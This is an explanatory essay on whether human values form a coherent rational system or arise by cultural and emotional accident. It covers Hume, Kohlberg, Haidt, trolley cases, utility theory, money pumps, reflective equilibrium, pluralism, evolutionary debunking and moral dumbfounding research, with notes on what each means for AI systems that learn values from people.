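# Are human values a rational structure or an accident of culture and emotion?

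## What it would mean for a person's values to fit together

Most adults have opinions about lying, debts, eating animals, looking after parents and jumping queues. Moral philosophers and moral psychologists study whether the things a person cares about and the moral judgments they make form a system. According to the structure view, a person's values largely fit together, and one can derive them from one another or from a few principles. According to the accident view, they come from culture, upbringing and emotion and have no underlying system. The answer matters to anyone building an AI system that learns values from people's choices, ratings or words, because the system has to extend what it learned from some cases to others. If a few principles explain the cases, the system can infer them and apply them to new ones. Otherwise, it has to rely on its designer's assumptions.

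The question is about what people value, and a person's values could fit together perfectly and still be vile. *Morality* (Barrett, 2026) separates the descriptive sense of the word "morality", which concerns what people value, from the normative sense, which concerns what is actually good or bad.

### Terms

A value is something a person treats as worth having or protecting across many situations, such as honesty, family or cleanliness. A preference ranks one option above another and need not be moral (tea over coffee). *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) defines a moral judgment as an evaluation of a person's actions or character as good or bad, measured against virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. A moral intuition is a moral judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. A moral principle is a general rule that, together with the facts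 of a case, yields a judgment on it.

Anyone who measures the coherence of moral judgments has to keep different kinds of judgment apart. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) distinguishes evaluations ("that was bad"), norm judgments ("that is forbidden"), judgments of wrongness and judgments of blame. In one experiment Malle describes, people considered the theft of clothes worth $1,000 by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad they thought the theft was, but not how morally wrong they thought it was. A researcher who treated these two questions as one could easily mistake the difference in answers for a contradiction.

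### The two views at their strongest

The structure view is persuasive because people easily judge cases they have never met. Nobody grows up with a rule about whether to tell the supermarket that its self-checkout missed an item, yet most people have an answer at once and can relate it to other answers they would give. Someone who had only memorized verdicts could not do this. Defenders can add that many moral disagreements turn out to be disagreements about facts. They can also point out that people follow a grammar they cannot state, so being unable to state their moral principles is weak evidence that they have none.

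The case for the accident view starts with the variety of sources our values come from. People acquire disgust at certain foods, loyalty to relatives, the manners of their household and the laws of their country in separate ways, and nothing forces them to reconcile these as they grow up. Barrett points out how arbitrary the content of a moral norm can be. In some countries, some people think it is a duty to wear clothes that show their religion, while others think such displays harm society. Models of cultural evolution show that arbitrary norms can spread so long as they benefit the group that shares them. A defender of the accident view will say that if values do look like a system, it is because people are good at finding reasons for them afterwards.

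### From Hume to Haidt

Rationalists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries held the boldest version of the structure view. John Locke thought the proposition "Where there is no Property, there is no Injustice", quoted in Philosophy Pages' *A Guide to Locke's Essay*, was as certain as anything in Euclid. It is certain because Locke understood injustice as the violation of a right to property, which is also why it does not help anyone decide who should own what. According to UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, Samuel Clarke frequently compared accepting clear cases of good and evil to accepting obvious truths of geometry.

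David Hume attacked this programme in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–1740). In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he first argues that moral convictions do not come from reason alone, because they move people to act, while reason only discovers truth and falsehood and moves nobody by itself. He then argues that if wrongness consisted in some relation that reason can detect, the same relation would be wrong wherever it occurred. But a sapling that overtops and destroys the oak that seeded it stands in the same relation to its parent as a parricide does to his victim, and nobody blames the sapling. Hume considers the objection that a tree has no will, and replies that the will only causes the relation and does not change it. This reply is the weakest step, since a rationalist can answer that killing someone knowingly is a different relation from outgrowing them.

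Hume thought that values originate in emotion but also have a derivable structure, so it would be wrong to count him as a founder of the accident view. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, he calls morality "more properly felt than judg'd of", but denies that each duty has its own feeling. He argues that our duties are practically infinite in number, so no infant could be born with an instinct for every one, and a few general principles must produce them all.

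Two centuries later the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg took the rationalist side and studied how people reason about moral dilemmas. His best-known dilemma concerns Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist charges $2,000 for a small dose of a drug containing radium that cost him $200. Heinz can borrow only about half the price, so he breaks in to steal the drug. *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971) reports a survey of American adults in which 75 percent said the theft was wrong, though most said they might do it. Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasoning than in their verdicts, and he sorted that reasoning into six stages. Children first judge acts by the consequences for themselves, then by their society's conventions, and may eventually judge by principles of their own.

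Kohlberg concluded from interviews in several cultures that the same basic values and the same steps occur everywhere. He wrote that a culture may directly produce the belief that eating pork is wrong, but it does not produce principles such as considering the welfare of others. He rejected what he called the "bag of virtues", a list of admirable traits such as honesty and loyalty, because everyone has a different list and what one person calls integrity another may call stubbornness. The accident view takes values to be much like such a list. Kohlberg's successors have since narrowed his claims. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) replaced stages with looser "schemas" and judged theories of this type most useful for institutions, rules and roles. That leaves out much of daily life, where people mostly judge those they deal with face to face.

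Haidt's 2001 paper reversed Kohlberg's order of reasoning and judgment. In his social intuitionist model, a person perceives an act and judges it by intuition, then looks for arguments only if somebody asks, as a lawyer would for a client. Those arguments influence other people by triggering new intuitions in them, and people are also swayed simply by knowing that their friends condemn something. Haidt allows that a person can also reason privately to a judgment, or call up a competing intuition by imagining someone else's position, but he expects both to be less common. Part of his evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people keep to a judgment while admitting that they have no reason for it.

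One of Haidt's examples shows how hard the two accounts are to tell apart. Elliot Turiel and colleagues had found that young adults who believed life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while those who believed it begins later generally did not. They took the judgment to follow from the belief. Haidt answered that the opposition might come first, as a gut feeling, and that people might then adopt the belief to justify it. Either way, the person's belief and judgment fit together, so we can't tell from the fit alone which produced the other.

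Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact, because much of his evidence came from outside the study of morality. The model is also about what causes judgments, and a fast, unexplained intuition could still come from an orderly system, as a native speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical usually does.

### The trolley and the footbridge

Philosophers and psychologists have tested ideas about moral structure on one pair of cases more than any other. In Philippa Foot's original 1967 example, the driver of a runaway tram must steer onto either a track with five workmen on it or a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson changed the tram to a trolley in 1976 and added variations. In the usual modern version of the trolley case, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the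 five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

Most people approve of pulling the lever and condemn the push, according to a New Statesman column (2025). But in an experiment by Malle and colleagues, only 65 percent called diverting the trolley permissible.

These two verdicts contradict each other only for someone who also believes that nothing of moral importance differs between the cases, and philosophers have long searched for a difference. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson sets out Foot's proposal, which compares the driver with a surgeon who could cut up one healthy patient to save five others. The surgeon must choose between killing one and letting five die, and killing is worse than letting die. The driver kills somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill fewer. The proposal explains the footbridge verdict, because a person who declines to push lets five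 die and kills nobody. It doesn't explain the lever verdict, because a bystander who does nothing also lets five die and kills nobody, yet most people would have him pull the lever. Someone who holds the structure view will keep looking for a better principle. Someone who holds the accident view will suspect that shoving a man is simply more upsetting than pulling a lever, an idea that Joshua Greene's dual-process model develops.

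### Four properties that can come apart

"Coherent" can mean at least four things. Stability is giving the same judgment on the same case at different times. Consistency is holding judgments that do not contradict one another, including when the same case is described in equivalent ways. Derivability is how far a person's particular judgments follow from a smaller set of values or principles. Contingency, which the accident view stresses, is how much a person's values would differ if their culture, upbringing or emotional make-up had been different.

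Take a woman, Ana, with six everyday judgments:

- A finder must hand in a lost wallet.
- A wedding guest may praise a dull speech.
- A grown child must visit a sick parent.
- Nobody should eat dog.
- A shop may give a discount to customers who pay cash.
- A shop may not add a surcharge for customers who pay by card.

Suppose a lamp costs 100 euros in cash and 105 by card, whether the owner writes "discount" or "surcharge" on the sign. Ana approves of one sign and objects to the other. If she gives the same answers in March and October, her judgments are stable but not consistent.

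If she drops the sixth judgment, the remaining five do not contradict one another, but they still do not follow from any obviously shorter list. A rule about other people's property settles the question of the wallet but not that of the dog, and a friend who knew four of her answers could not work out the fifth. This kind of consistency is easy to achieve, because judgments on unrelated matters cannot conflict.

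A person's values can be consistent without being stable. Bob, a high school senior Kohlberg interviewed, told him, "When I'm in a cynical mood, I take a cynical view of morals". Bob's views might agree with each other on any given day but differ from his views the day before.

Ana's brother derives all his judgments from two principles, never to deceive anyone and never to hurt anyone needlessly. When the groom asks him about the dull speech, the first forbids praise and the second requires it. His judgments follow from his principles but contradict each other. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so deriving judgments from principles is worth little unless the principles are consistent.

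Ana's neighbour Ruth decides every case by asking what would leave the people concerned best off. Her judgments are stable, consistent and derivable, but they are highly contingent because she learned the principle from her grandfather. If she had grown up two streets away, she would have learned to ask what her elders expect. Ana's judgment about sick parents, by contrast, is hardly contingent if nearly every upbringing produces it, and it may not be derivable from anything else she believes.

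Ruth knows her principle, but when a researcher finds a principle that fits someone else's judgments, the fit doesn't show that the person ever used it. Any five judgments will fit several principles. There is stronger evidence if a principle chosen to fit five judgments correctly predicts a sixth.

### Transitivity and utility functions

Economists define consistent preferences precisely. A ≽ B means that a person thinks A is at least as good as B. The preferences are complete if, for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both. They are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. A utility function u assigns a number to each option, and it represents the preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

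For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. If the function exists, the preferences have both properties because ≥ on numbers does. For the converse, let u(A) be the number of options, including A itself, that A is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A ≽ B fails, then by completeness B is strictly better than A. In that case u(B) counts every option that u(A) counts and also B itself, so u(B) > u(A).

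Suppose Ana would rather visit her father than help a friend move house, and would rather help the friend than stay at home. If she also prefers the visit to staying at home, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent her preferences. The numbers 300, 7 and 1 can too, because only their order matters. Economists add assumptions about choices between gambles to give meaning to the gaps between the numbers. If Ana would instead rather stay at home than visit her father, her preferences are circular and no numbers can represent them. The number for the visit would have to be higher than the number for helping her friend, which would have to be higher than the number for staying at home, which would have to be higher than the number for the visit. She might also pay a little each time she swaps one option for another she prefers, and after three swaps have her original option and less money.

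Someone who ranked a hundred options by drawing lots, and then kept to that ranking, would have a valid utility function. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) tests whether a series of choices could come from maximizing a single ranking. Passing it is therefore evidence that a person's values are consistent, but not that they can be derived from more basic principles.

### Where the two views really part

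The accident view claims both that values come from culture and emotion and that they form no system. The first claim does not establish the second, just as the accident of birth that determines which language a child learns does not prevent that language from having a grammar. Values that come from emotion could be orderly because they rest on a few principles of feeling, as Hume proposed, or because of what Haidt calls coherence motives. Haidt says people find internal contradictions threatening and readily change their beliefs to remove them. This is a poor way to find the truth, but over the years it could make a haphazard collection of values fairly consistent. Variation between cultures can also make values look less orderly than they are. Barrett raises the possibility that different rules about what to wear to a wedding rest on a shared principle of not being rude.

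A defender of the structure view can therefore grant that values have a messy history. The two sides disagree mainly about derivability and, to a lesser degree, consistency. The table gives the results one would expect if a strong form of each view were true. A defender who claims only that values "largely" fit together can accept some failures. In the row on emotion, only feelings irrelevant to the case count against structure, since sympathy for a victim may be a good input to a principle.

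| Kind of study | If the structure view is right | If the accident view is right | Property it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | A short list of principles yields most judgments, including those on new cases | Each list meets counterexamples, and the repairs make it nearly as long as the judgments | Derivability |
| Requests for reasons | People give reasons that support the judgment, and revise it when the reasons fail | People keep the judgment after their reasons fail | Derivability |
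| Changes of wording, order or method of asking | Equivalent questions get the same answer | Answers shift with the wording | Consistency |
| Experiments and clinical cases on emotion | Irrelevant feelings barely affect judgments | Irrelevant feelings move judgments, and damage to emotion changes them | Contingency |
| Repeated choices | People choose the same way again, and their choices fit one ranking | Choices drift and run in circles | Stability, consistency |
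| Questionnaires | A few dimensions account for most of the answers | Answers on one value tell little about answers on others | Derivability, indirectly |
| Comparisons across cultures | Principles recur, and local rules differ with circumstances | The principles themselves differ | Contingency |
| Learning and revision | People generalize from few cases, and related judgments change together | People pick up judgments singly, and a change in one leaves its neighbours alone | Derivability, contingency |

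Questionnaires give only indirect evidence about whether one value can be derived from another, because they compare people with one another. If people who value tradition also tend to value obedience, the two values are correlated across a population, but this does not show whether any one person could derive either from the other.

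## Philosophical arguments about whether values can be derived from a few principles

### The money pump

A person like Ana whose preferences run in a circle might pay for a series of swaps and end up where she started. Philosophers call this the money-pump argument and use it to show that circular preferences are irrational. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson imagines a newly hired professor in 1955 with three possible contracts:

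- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title makes up for $500 less. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. She starts with A. The dean charges her $20 to exchange it for C, $20 to exchange C for B and $20 to exchange B for A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

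A professor who knew about all three offers could protect herself. After the first exchange, she would see that accepting B would lead her to pay again for A. Her choice would be between C at a total cost of $20 and A at a total cost of $60, so she would keep C. Gustafsson answers with a different series of offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let her keep A and make no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer her B for nothing, and if she refuses that, C for nothing. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would accept C at the last offer, because she prefers it to A. At the second offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So at the first offer she is choosing between B and keeping A for $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

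She could also escape by resolving to refuse everything and sticking to it. *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* (Levy, 2014) argues that such objections, in which a person avoids exploitation without becoming more rational, work even against a newer version of the argument designed to get round them. Gustafsson replies that he is criticizing the structure of her preferences, whatever she does about it. He adds that it doesn't matter how rarely anyone meets such a dean, because rationality shouldn't depend on luck.

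If Gustafsson is right, people have a reason to make their preferences consistent. But his argument would be just as good if everyone's preferences were circular, so it isn't evidence that anyone's are consistent. He describes how circular preferences can easily arise. Someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two and three, so they prefer the cup with less sugar in each pair. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three.

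Traders could learn consistency from their losses because they meet similar offers every day. But nobody charges people to exchange one family duty for another, so people don't have such losses to learn from when their views about those duties are inconsistent.

The classic money pump argument also covers only preferences that run in a circle, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. It misses other failures of transitivity, such as being indifferent between A and B and between B and C while preferring A to C. Gustafsson has tried to extend the argument to these cases.

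A harder problem is deciding what counts as the same option. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. They might explain that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, so it is a different option from staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and their preferences are not circular. But if people could draw any distinction they liked, no series of choices would be inconsistent. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same only if it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. Anyone who tests a person's values for consistency must therefore first decide which differences are worth caring about, which is itself a value judgment.

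### Reflective equilibrium

A consistent ranking may not follow from any principle. Moral philosophers mostly look for principles using a method that John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with "considered" judgments, which they made when they were well informed and calm and had nothing to gain. They then look for principles that account for these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise one or the other, continuing until their principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

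In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, people fit principles to the judgments they already have and smooth out a few irregularities. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories about such things as psychology and personal identity. Norman Daniels defended the wide version in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (1979). He thought that if a moral theory consisted only of judgments and the principles that generate them, nobody could justify it without giving the judgments a special authority. The background theories can help only if they rest on something other than the same judgments, because otherwise a person is counting one conviction twice.

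Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, works through an example with the trolley and footbridge cases. A person begins with three judgments:

- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- A bystander must not shove a man off a bridge to save five.

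They consider the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing somebody. As with Foot's proposal, only the verdict on diverting the trolley doesn't fit. They could give up the verdict or look for a better principle. Freivogel uses a computer model that gives each combination of judgments and principles a score:

Z = 0.55A + 0.35S + 0.10F

A measures how well the principles account for the current judgments, S measures how much follows from the principles relative to their number, and F measures how close the current judgments are to the original ones. The model's output retains the principle and includes the judgment that the bystander must not divert the trolley. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had defended diverting it for decades, reached the same conclusion in 2008.

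All the judgments follow from one principle only at the end of this process, so the order is at least partly made. We therefore learn little about the values a philosopher started with from how tidy the final system is, and more from how many judgments they had to give up. Someone who found a short list of principles after changing one judgment in fifty, and then agreed with what the list implied about fifty new cases, would have found an order that was mostly there already. Here the person gave up one judgment in three. They would have kept all three if F had carried all the weight, and no fact about morality or psychology determines that F's weight should be 0.10.

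Rawls wanted the principles to describe a person's moral sensibility, but this conflicts with his allowing that reflection might change it radically. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected to Rawls's advice to discard hesitant judgments, because leaving out some of a person's judgments is an odd way to describe their moral capacity. An AI designer who asks people for their values after long reflection will face the same difficulty, since the answers may describe values that the reflection produced rather than those the people held before.

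If everyone who reflected carefully reached the same judgments, we might suspect that they had discovered something. Rawls left open whether even one person would always reach the same equilibrium. Freivogel simulated pairs of thinkers who judged the same seven sentences and accepted the same arguments, but started with different random judgments. In 2,444 pairs, each thinker had exactly one possible end point, and in 648 of these pairs (27 percent) both thinkers had the same one. Complete agreement is a demanding test, so Freivogel also measured the share of pairs whose judgments didn't contradict each other, which rose from 7 percent before reflection to 31 percent after it.

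Reflection also narrowed the range of views. In a typical set of simulations, about 870 starting points led to only 22 end points. The method ruled out many combinations of judgments but no single judgment, since for every sentence, some end point included it and another included its negation.

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) found less agreement using a different simulation. Its ten thinkers judged cases made up of five yes-or-no features. Each thinker's principle consisted of a model case and a limit on how much other cases could differ from it. When a principle conflicted with an intuition, a thinker could change the model case, move the limit, drop the intuition or postpone the case. The ten usually reached close to ten different equilibria. They agreed much more if they started with the same principle, considered the cases in the same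 order, ranked the features the same way and resolved conflicts by the same method. They agreed less when they had more intuitions, because each intuition gave them another occasion to change their principles.

The thinkers in both models can't talk to each other and start from random judgments, whereas people who grew up in the same town already agree about a great deal. So we can't infer from the simulations how far real people would converge. The simulations do suggest that if people converge, it may be because of what they agreed on at the start, which their shared upbringing could explain.

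### Several basic values

Reflective equilibrium doesn't have to end in a short list of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a definition from the index of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* that requires only that a person's judgments "at all levels of generality" be in line with one another. A person with a thousand particular judgments and no principles could meet that definition. Pluralists hold a position between having no principles and having a single supreme one. They believe in several basic values that can't be derived from one another.

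W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) gives the classic list of what he called "prima facie" duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, return favours, distribute things justly, help others, improve ourselves and avoid harming people. A prima facie duty always counts in favour of an act, but a weightier one can override it. Suppose Ana has promised to help a friend move house, but her father falls ill that day. Her promise is a reason to go to the friend, and what her father has done for her is a reason to go to him. Ross had no formula for weighing the two. He thought she has to judge the particular case and can't be certain she is right.

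Ross's theory would help Ana's brother, whose two principles required him both to praise the groom's dull speech and not to praise it. If he treats them as prima facie duties, they become consistent, because honesty can count against praising the speech while kindness counts in favour of it. But he can no longer derive what to say from the two principles.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams argued that a clash between two obligations is less like a contradiction between two beliefs than like a conflict between two desires that circumstances prevent someone from satisfying together. Someone who finds that two of their beliefs contradict each other should give one up, and the discarded belief then has no further claim on them. But if Ana goes to her father, she still owes her friend an apology and perhaps her next free Saturday. Her regret is a sign that she still holds the value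 she didn't act on, so a researcher shouldn't take it as evidence that her values are confused.

Isaiah Berlin made a similar claim about whole societies in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He denied that any single formula could bring all human ends into harmony, and thought people would always have to trade liberty against equality. A defender of the structure view might answer that we haven't found the formula yet. It is hard to prove that no such formula exists, but centuries of failed attempts to find one are some evidence for Berlin's claim.

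Some choices between values seem to have no ranking. Suppose Ana can't say whether she would rather be a nurse or a carpenter. If the two were exactly equal for her, any small improvement to one, such as a nursing job on a slightly better ward, would decide the matter, but often it doesn't. Ruth Chang uses this argument in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) to show that two options can be unequal without either being better. She concludes that they may be "on a par", a fourth way for options to compare besides better, worse and equal. Others say that they are incomparable.

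In either case, no utility function can represent Ana's preferences. If neither nursing job is better or worse than carpentry, each would need the same number as carpentry. But then the two nursing jobs would have the same number as each other, and Ana prefers one of them. Her preferences break the assumption of completeness. They can still be orderly, as two sets of made-up scores show:

| Job | Usefulness | Enjoyment |
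|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8 | 4 |
| Nurse on a better ward | 8 | 5 |
| Carpenter | 4 | 8 |

Suppose one job is better than another if it scores at least as high on both values and higher on one. The job on the better ward is then better than the job on the ordinary ward, and neither is better or worse than carpentry. Two values and one rule are enough to produce this whole pattern, which no single ranking could produce.

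Gustafsson thinks such gaps in a person's preferences are irrational too. Ana could exchange the better nursing job for carpentry, and then carpentry for the worse nursing job, without ever choosing something she ranks lower than what she has. She would end up with a worse job than her first. This money pump is weaker than the dean's, because nothing compels her to make the second exchange. She can also remember what she gave up and refuse to settle for less. Gustafsson rules that out by assuming that only the options still open to a person should guide their choice. Pluralists can reasonably reject this assumption, since people often care how they came to face a choice.

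Under pluralism, values can't be fully derived from a list of duties, because the list doesn't include how much weight each duty has. Values could still have a rational structure, since seven duties are far fewer than the judgments they help to explain. Ana may also weigh duties in a regular way that she can't put into words. If someone who had watched her settle twenty conflicts could predict how she would settle the next ten, her values would be more derivable than Ross believed. The accident view would gain support if nobody could predict this, or if people had to keep adding duties to fit each new case.

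### Evolutionary debunking

Some philosophers, called debunkers, think the origin of our basic values undermines them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Debunkers say that natural selection shaped our values much as the pill shaped your belief.

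The best-known version is in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006). Sharon Street directs it at realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Either this influence has something to do with independent truths about value, or it doesn't.
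3. If it doesn't, our values could be true only by an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If it does, the obvious explanation is that recognizing these truths helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce. But there is a better explanation that doesn't mention such truths.
5. So realists can't explain how we could know what is good.

To support the first premise, Street lists judgments that people make in nearly every culture, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that someone who has helped us deserves help in return. People who thought the opposite would have left fewer descendants. She thinks selection influenced these judgments indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies that we share with chimpanzees. If we had evolved like lions, she suggests, we might think it acceptable for a male to kill another male's offspring. She admits that her evolutionary story is partly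 speculation.

To support the fourth premise, Street compares a value judgment to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, since both connect a situation with a useful response. Returning favours would have helped our ancestors whether or not there was an independent truth that one ought to return them, so such a truth adds nothing to the explanation of why we judge that we ought to.

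A realist may reply that people have spent thousands of years reflecting on their values and correcting them. Street answers that we can test a value only against our other values, and selection shaped those too. She compares this to sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". If she is right, reflective equilibrium can make our values more coherent without bringing them closer to an independent truth.

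Another reply is that the argument proves too much, because evolution also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to believe something. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a philosophy seminar handout, presents the objection that Street's reasoning would then also refute realism about reasons for belief, and that it seems absurd for what we have reason to believe to depend on our attitudes. The objection has some force, because Street needs reasons for belief to support her own premises. Debunkers can reply that an animal with false beliefs about where the predators are will soon be eaten, while false beliefs about justice pose no such danger. This explains why our beliefs about predators are mostly true, but not what makes something a good reason to believe them.

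Other debunkers attack only some values. Most people would divert a trolley but wouldn't push a man off a bridge. Peter Singer's explanation is that our ancestors knew killing at close quarters for a very long time and developed a strong emotional response to it, while killing with a trolley became possible only recently. He sees no moral importance in the age of a method of killing. Joshua Greene likewise argues that such intuitions deserve less trust than reasoning about consequences. *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* (Freiman, 2015) describes a variation in which pulling a lever sends the trolley round a loop, where a large man's body will stop it. Most people approve of this, although it uses the man as a means, which makes it harder to defend the intuition against pushing by saying that pushing uses the man as a mere means.

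If Singer and Greene are right, their arguments discredit many of the judgments that keep people from deriving all values from one principle, such as doing the most good for everyone. That would help someone build a system of values, but it wouldn't show that people already have one, because the system would fit only the remaining judgments. It is also unclear why concern for everyone's good should survive. Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not universal benevolence. Street could answer that this benevolence probably grew out of tendencies to help relatives and allies, which selection favoured. Dale and Saad don't settle which debunking arguments succeed, and suggest a parliamentary approach to choosing values for AI.

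A debunked intuition may still be useful. Freiman considers a taxi driver whose passenger leaves without paying. Spending hours at a police station to recover a twenty-dollar fare isn't worth the driver's time, and one driver's effort hardly affects what other passengers do. But if no driver ever bothered, passengers would stop paying. Freiman concludes that by Greene's own standard, drivers should trust their wish to punish cheats rather than calculate. The principle of doing the most good would then support the intuition, although the driver doesn't derive it from that principle.

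Street rejects the idea that values need an independent truth behind them. In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own attitudes, so there is no independent truth that our evolved values could fail to match. We already think this way about etiquette, since we don't consider a handshake fraudulent because people elsewhere bow. But her view also implies that if we had evolved to approve of killing other males' offspring, we might have had no reason to stop. Many people find this hard to accept, and it is the main reason to remain a realist about values.

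A few evolutionary pressures may explain many of our values, but that wouldn't mean we could derive those values from one another. A mother who puts her child before a stranger isn't reasoning from a premise about genes.

### Kindness as an accident

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argue that human values are contingent without denying their authority. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess at why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. Imagining someone else's pain then came to cause real feeling. This happened before our ancestors could reason explicitly about alliances, so friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into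 a general goodwill. Aliens who could calculate degrees of kinship before they lived in large groups might never have developed it. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to become kind in the same way.

They call kindness a "glorious accident" and are glad it happened. Their account is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it, and we can't tell from one route to kindness how many others there are. They acknowledge this uncertainty, and say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders.

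They also think people would disagree about values even if everyone knew all the facts. Knowledge settles some disputes, as when legislators with different outlooks turned against leaded petrol once they knew it damaged children's brains. The number of disputes it could settle matters for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's earlier proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

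Yudkowsky and Soares argue only that values are contingent, and one of their own examples shows that a person can derive a great deal from a contingent value. They say the Christian belief that God made all human beings played an important part in ending slavery, and they doubt that people would have come to value everyone equally by just any path. The idea that everyone has equal standing is about as general as a moral principle can be. Someone who holds it can derive judgments about slavery, voting and the treatment of foreigners from it, even if it was unlikely that anyone would think of it.

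## Studies that ask people for their reasons

Psychologists have asked ordinary people to give the principles behind their moral judgments on the spot. If a judgment follows from a principle, the person should be able to say what makes the act wrong, and should reconsider if that feature turns out to be absent. Suppose Ana says nobody should eat dog because it is cruel to kill dogs for meat. An interviewer replies that the dog in question was killed by a car, and its owners cooked it afterwards. If Ana still objects but admits she can't say why, she is morally dumbfounded.

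### The Julie and Mark interviews

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed 30 students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France, decide to have sex. She takes the pill and he uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer.

The interviewer asked whether this was OK and rebutted every reason against it. When students mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point to the contraception. When they feared that the siblings would be hurt, the interviewer replied that nobody had been. At first 20 percent said the act was OK, and by the end 32 percent did. Many of the others eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

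Not all of the remaining 68 percent were dumbfounded, because someone can have a good reason for holding out against an interviewer. Haidt nevertheless made the interviews a central part of his case that intuition comes before reasoning. In his doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), Cillian McHugh found that this study, which never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, had long been the only direct evidence of dumbfounding.

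### Whether the students believed the story

The interviewer's rebuttals should persuade only people who accept that nobody came to harm. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story's claims, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for anyone close to them (20).

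The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. These 21 could choose reasons from a list, which included possible emotional harm to the siblings, and could add their own. Ten added that incest breaks a moral rule. The interviewer then told the students that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked for their reasons again. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from about two to 0.3. At some point, 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

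These 21 people looked like the dumbfounded students in Virginia, but at the end of the interview, all of them said they couldn't believe the incest would have no bad consequences. The researchers pointed out the mismatch to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible. Seven of the ten who had cited a moral rule also said they had no strong reason, although a rule against incest can apply even if no one suffers.

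So an interview can make people who have reasons seem to have none. It is less clear that they condemned the act because they believed it was harmful. They might have condemned it first and then assumed that something so wrong must cause harm. Royzman and colleagues grant that this may often happen. Some psychologists, however, argue that all moral judgment rests on perceived harm.

In a third study, 53 students judged the siblings and, four weeks later, answered two sets of questions. One set was about whether breaking a moral norm for fun is inherently wrong or wrong only if it harms someone. The other was about whether they could believe that Julie and Mark's act was harmless. Fourteen students thought that only harm could make such an act wrong and also believed that there was none. Four of them had condemned the siblings, although by their own standards they had no reason to.

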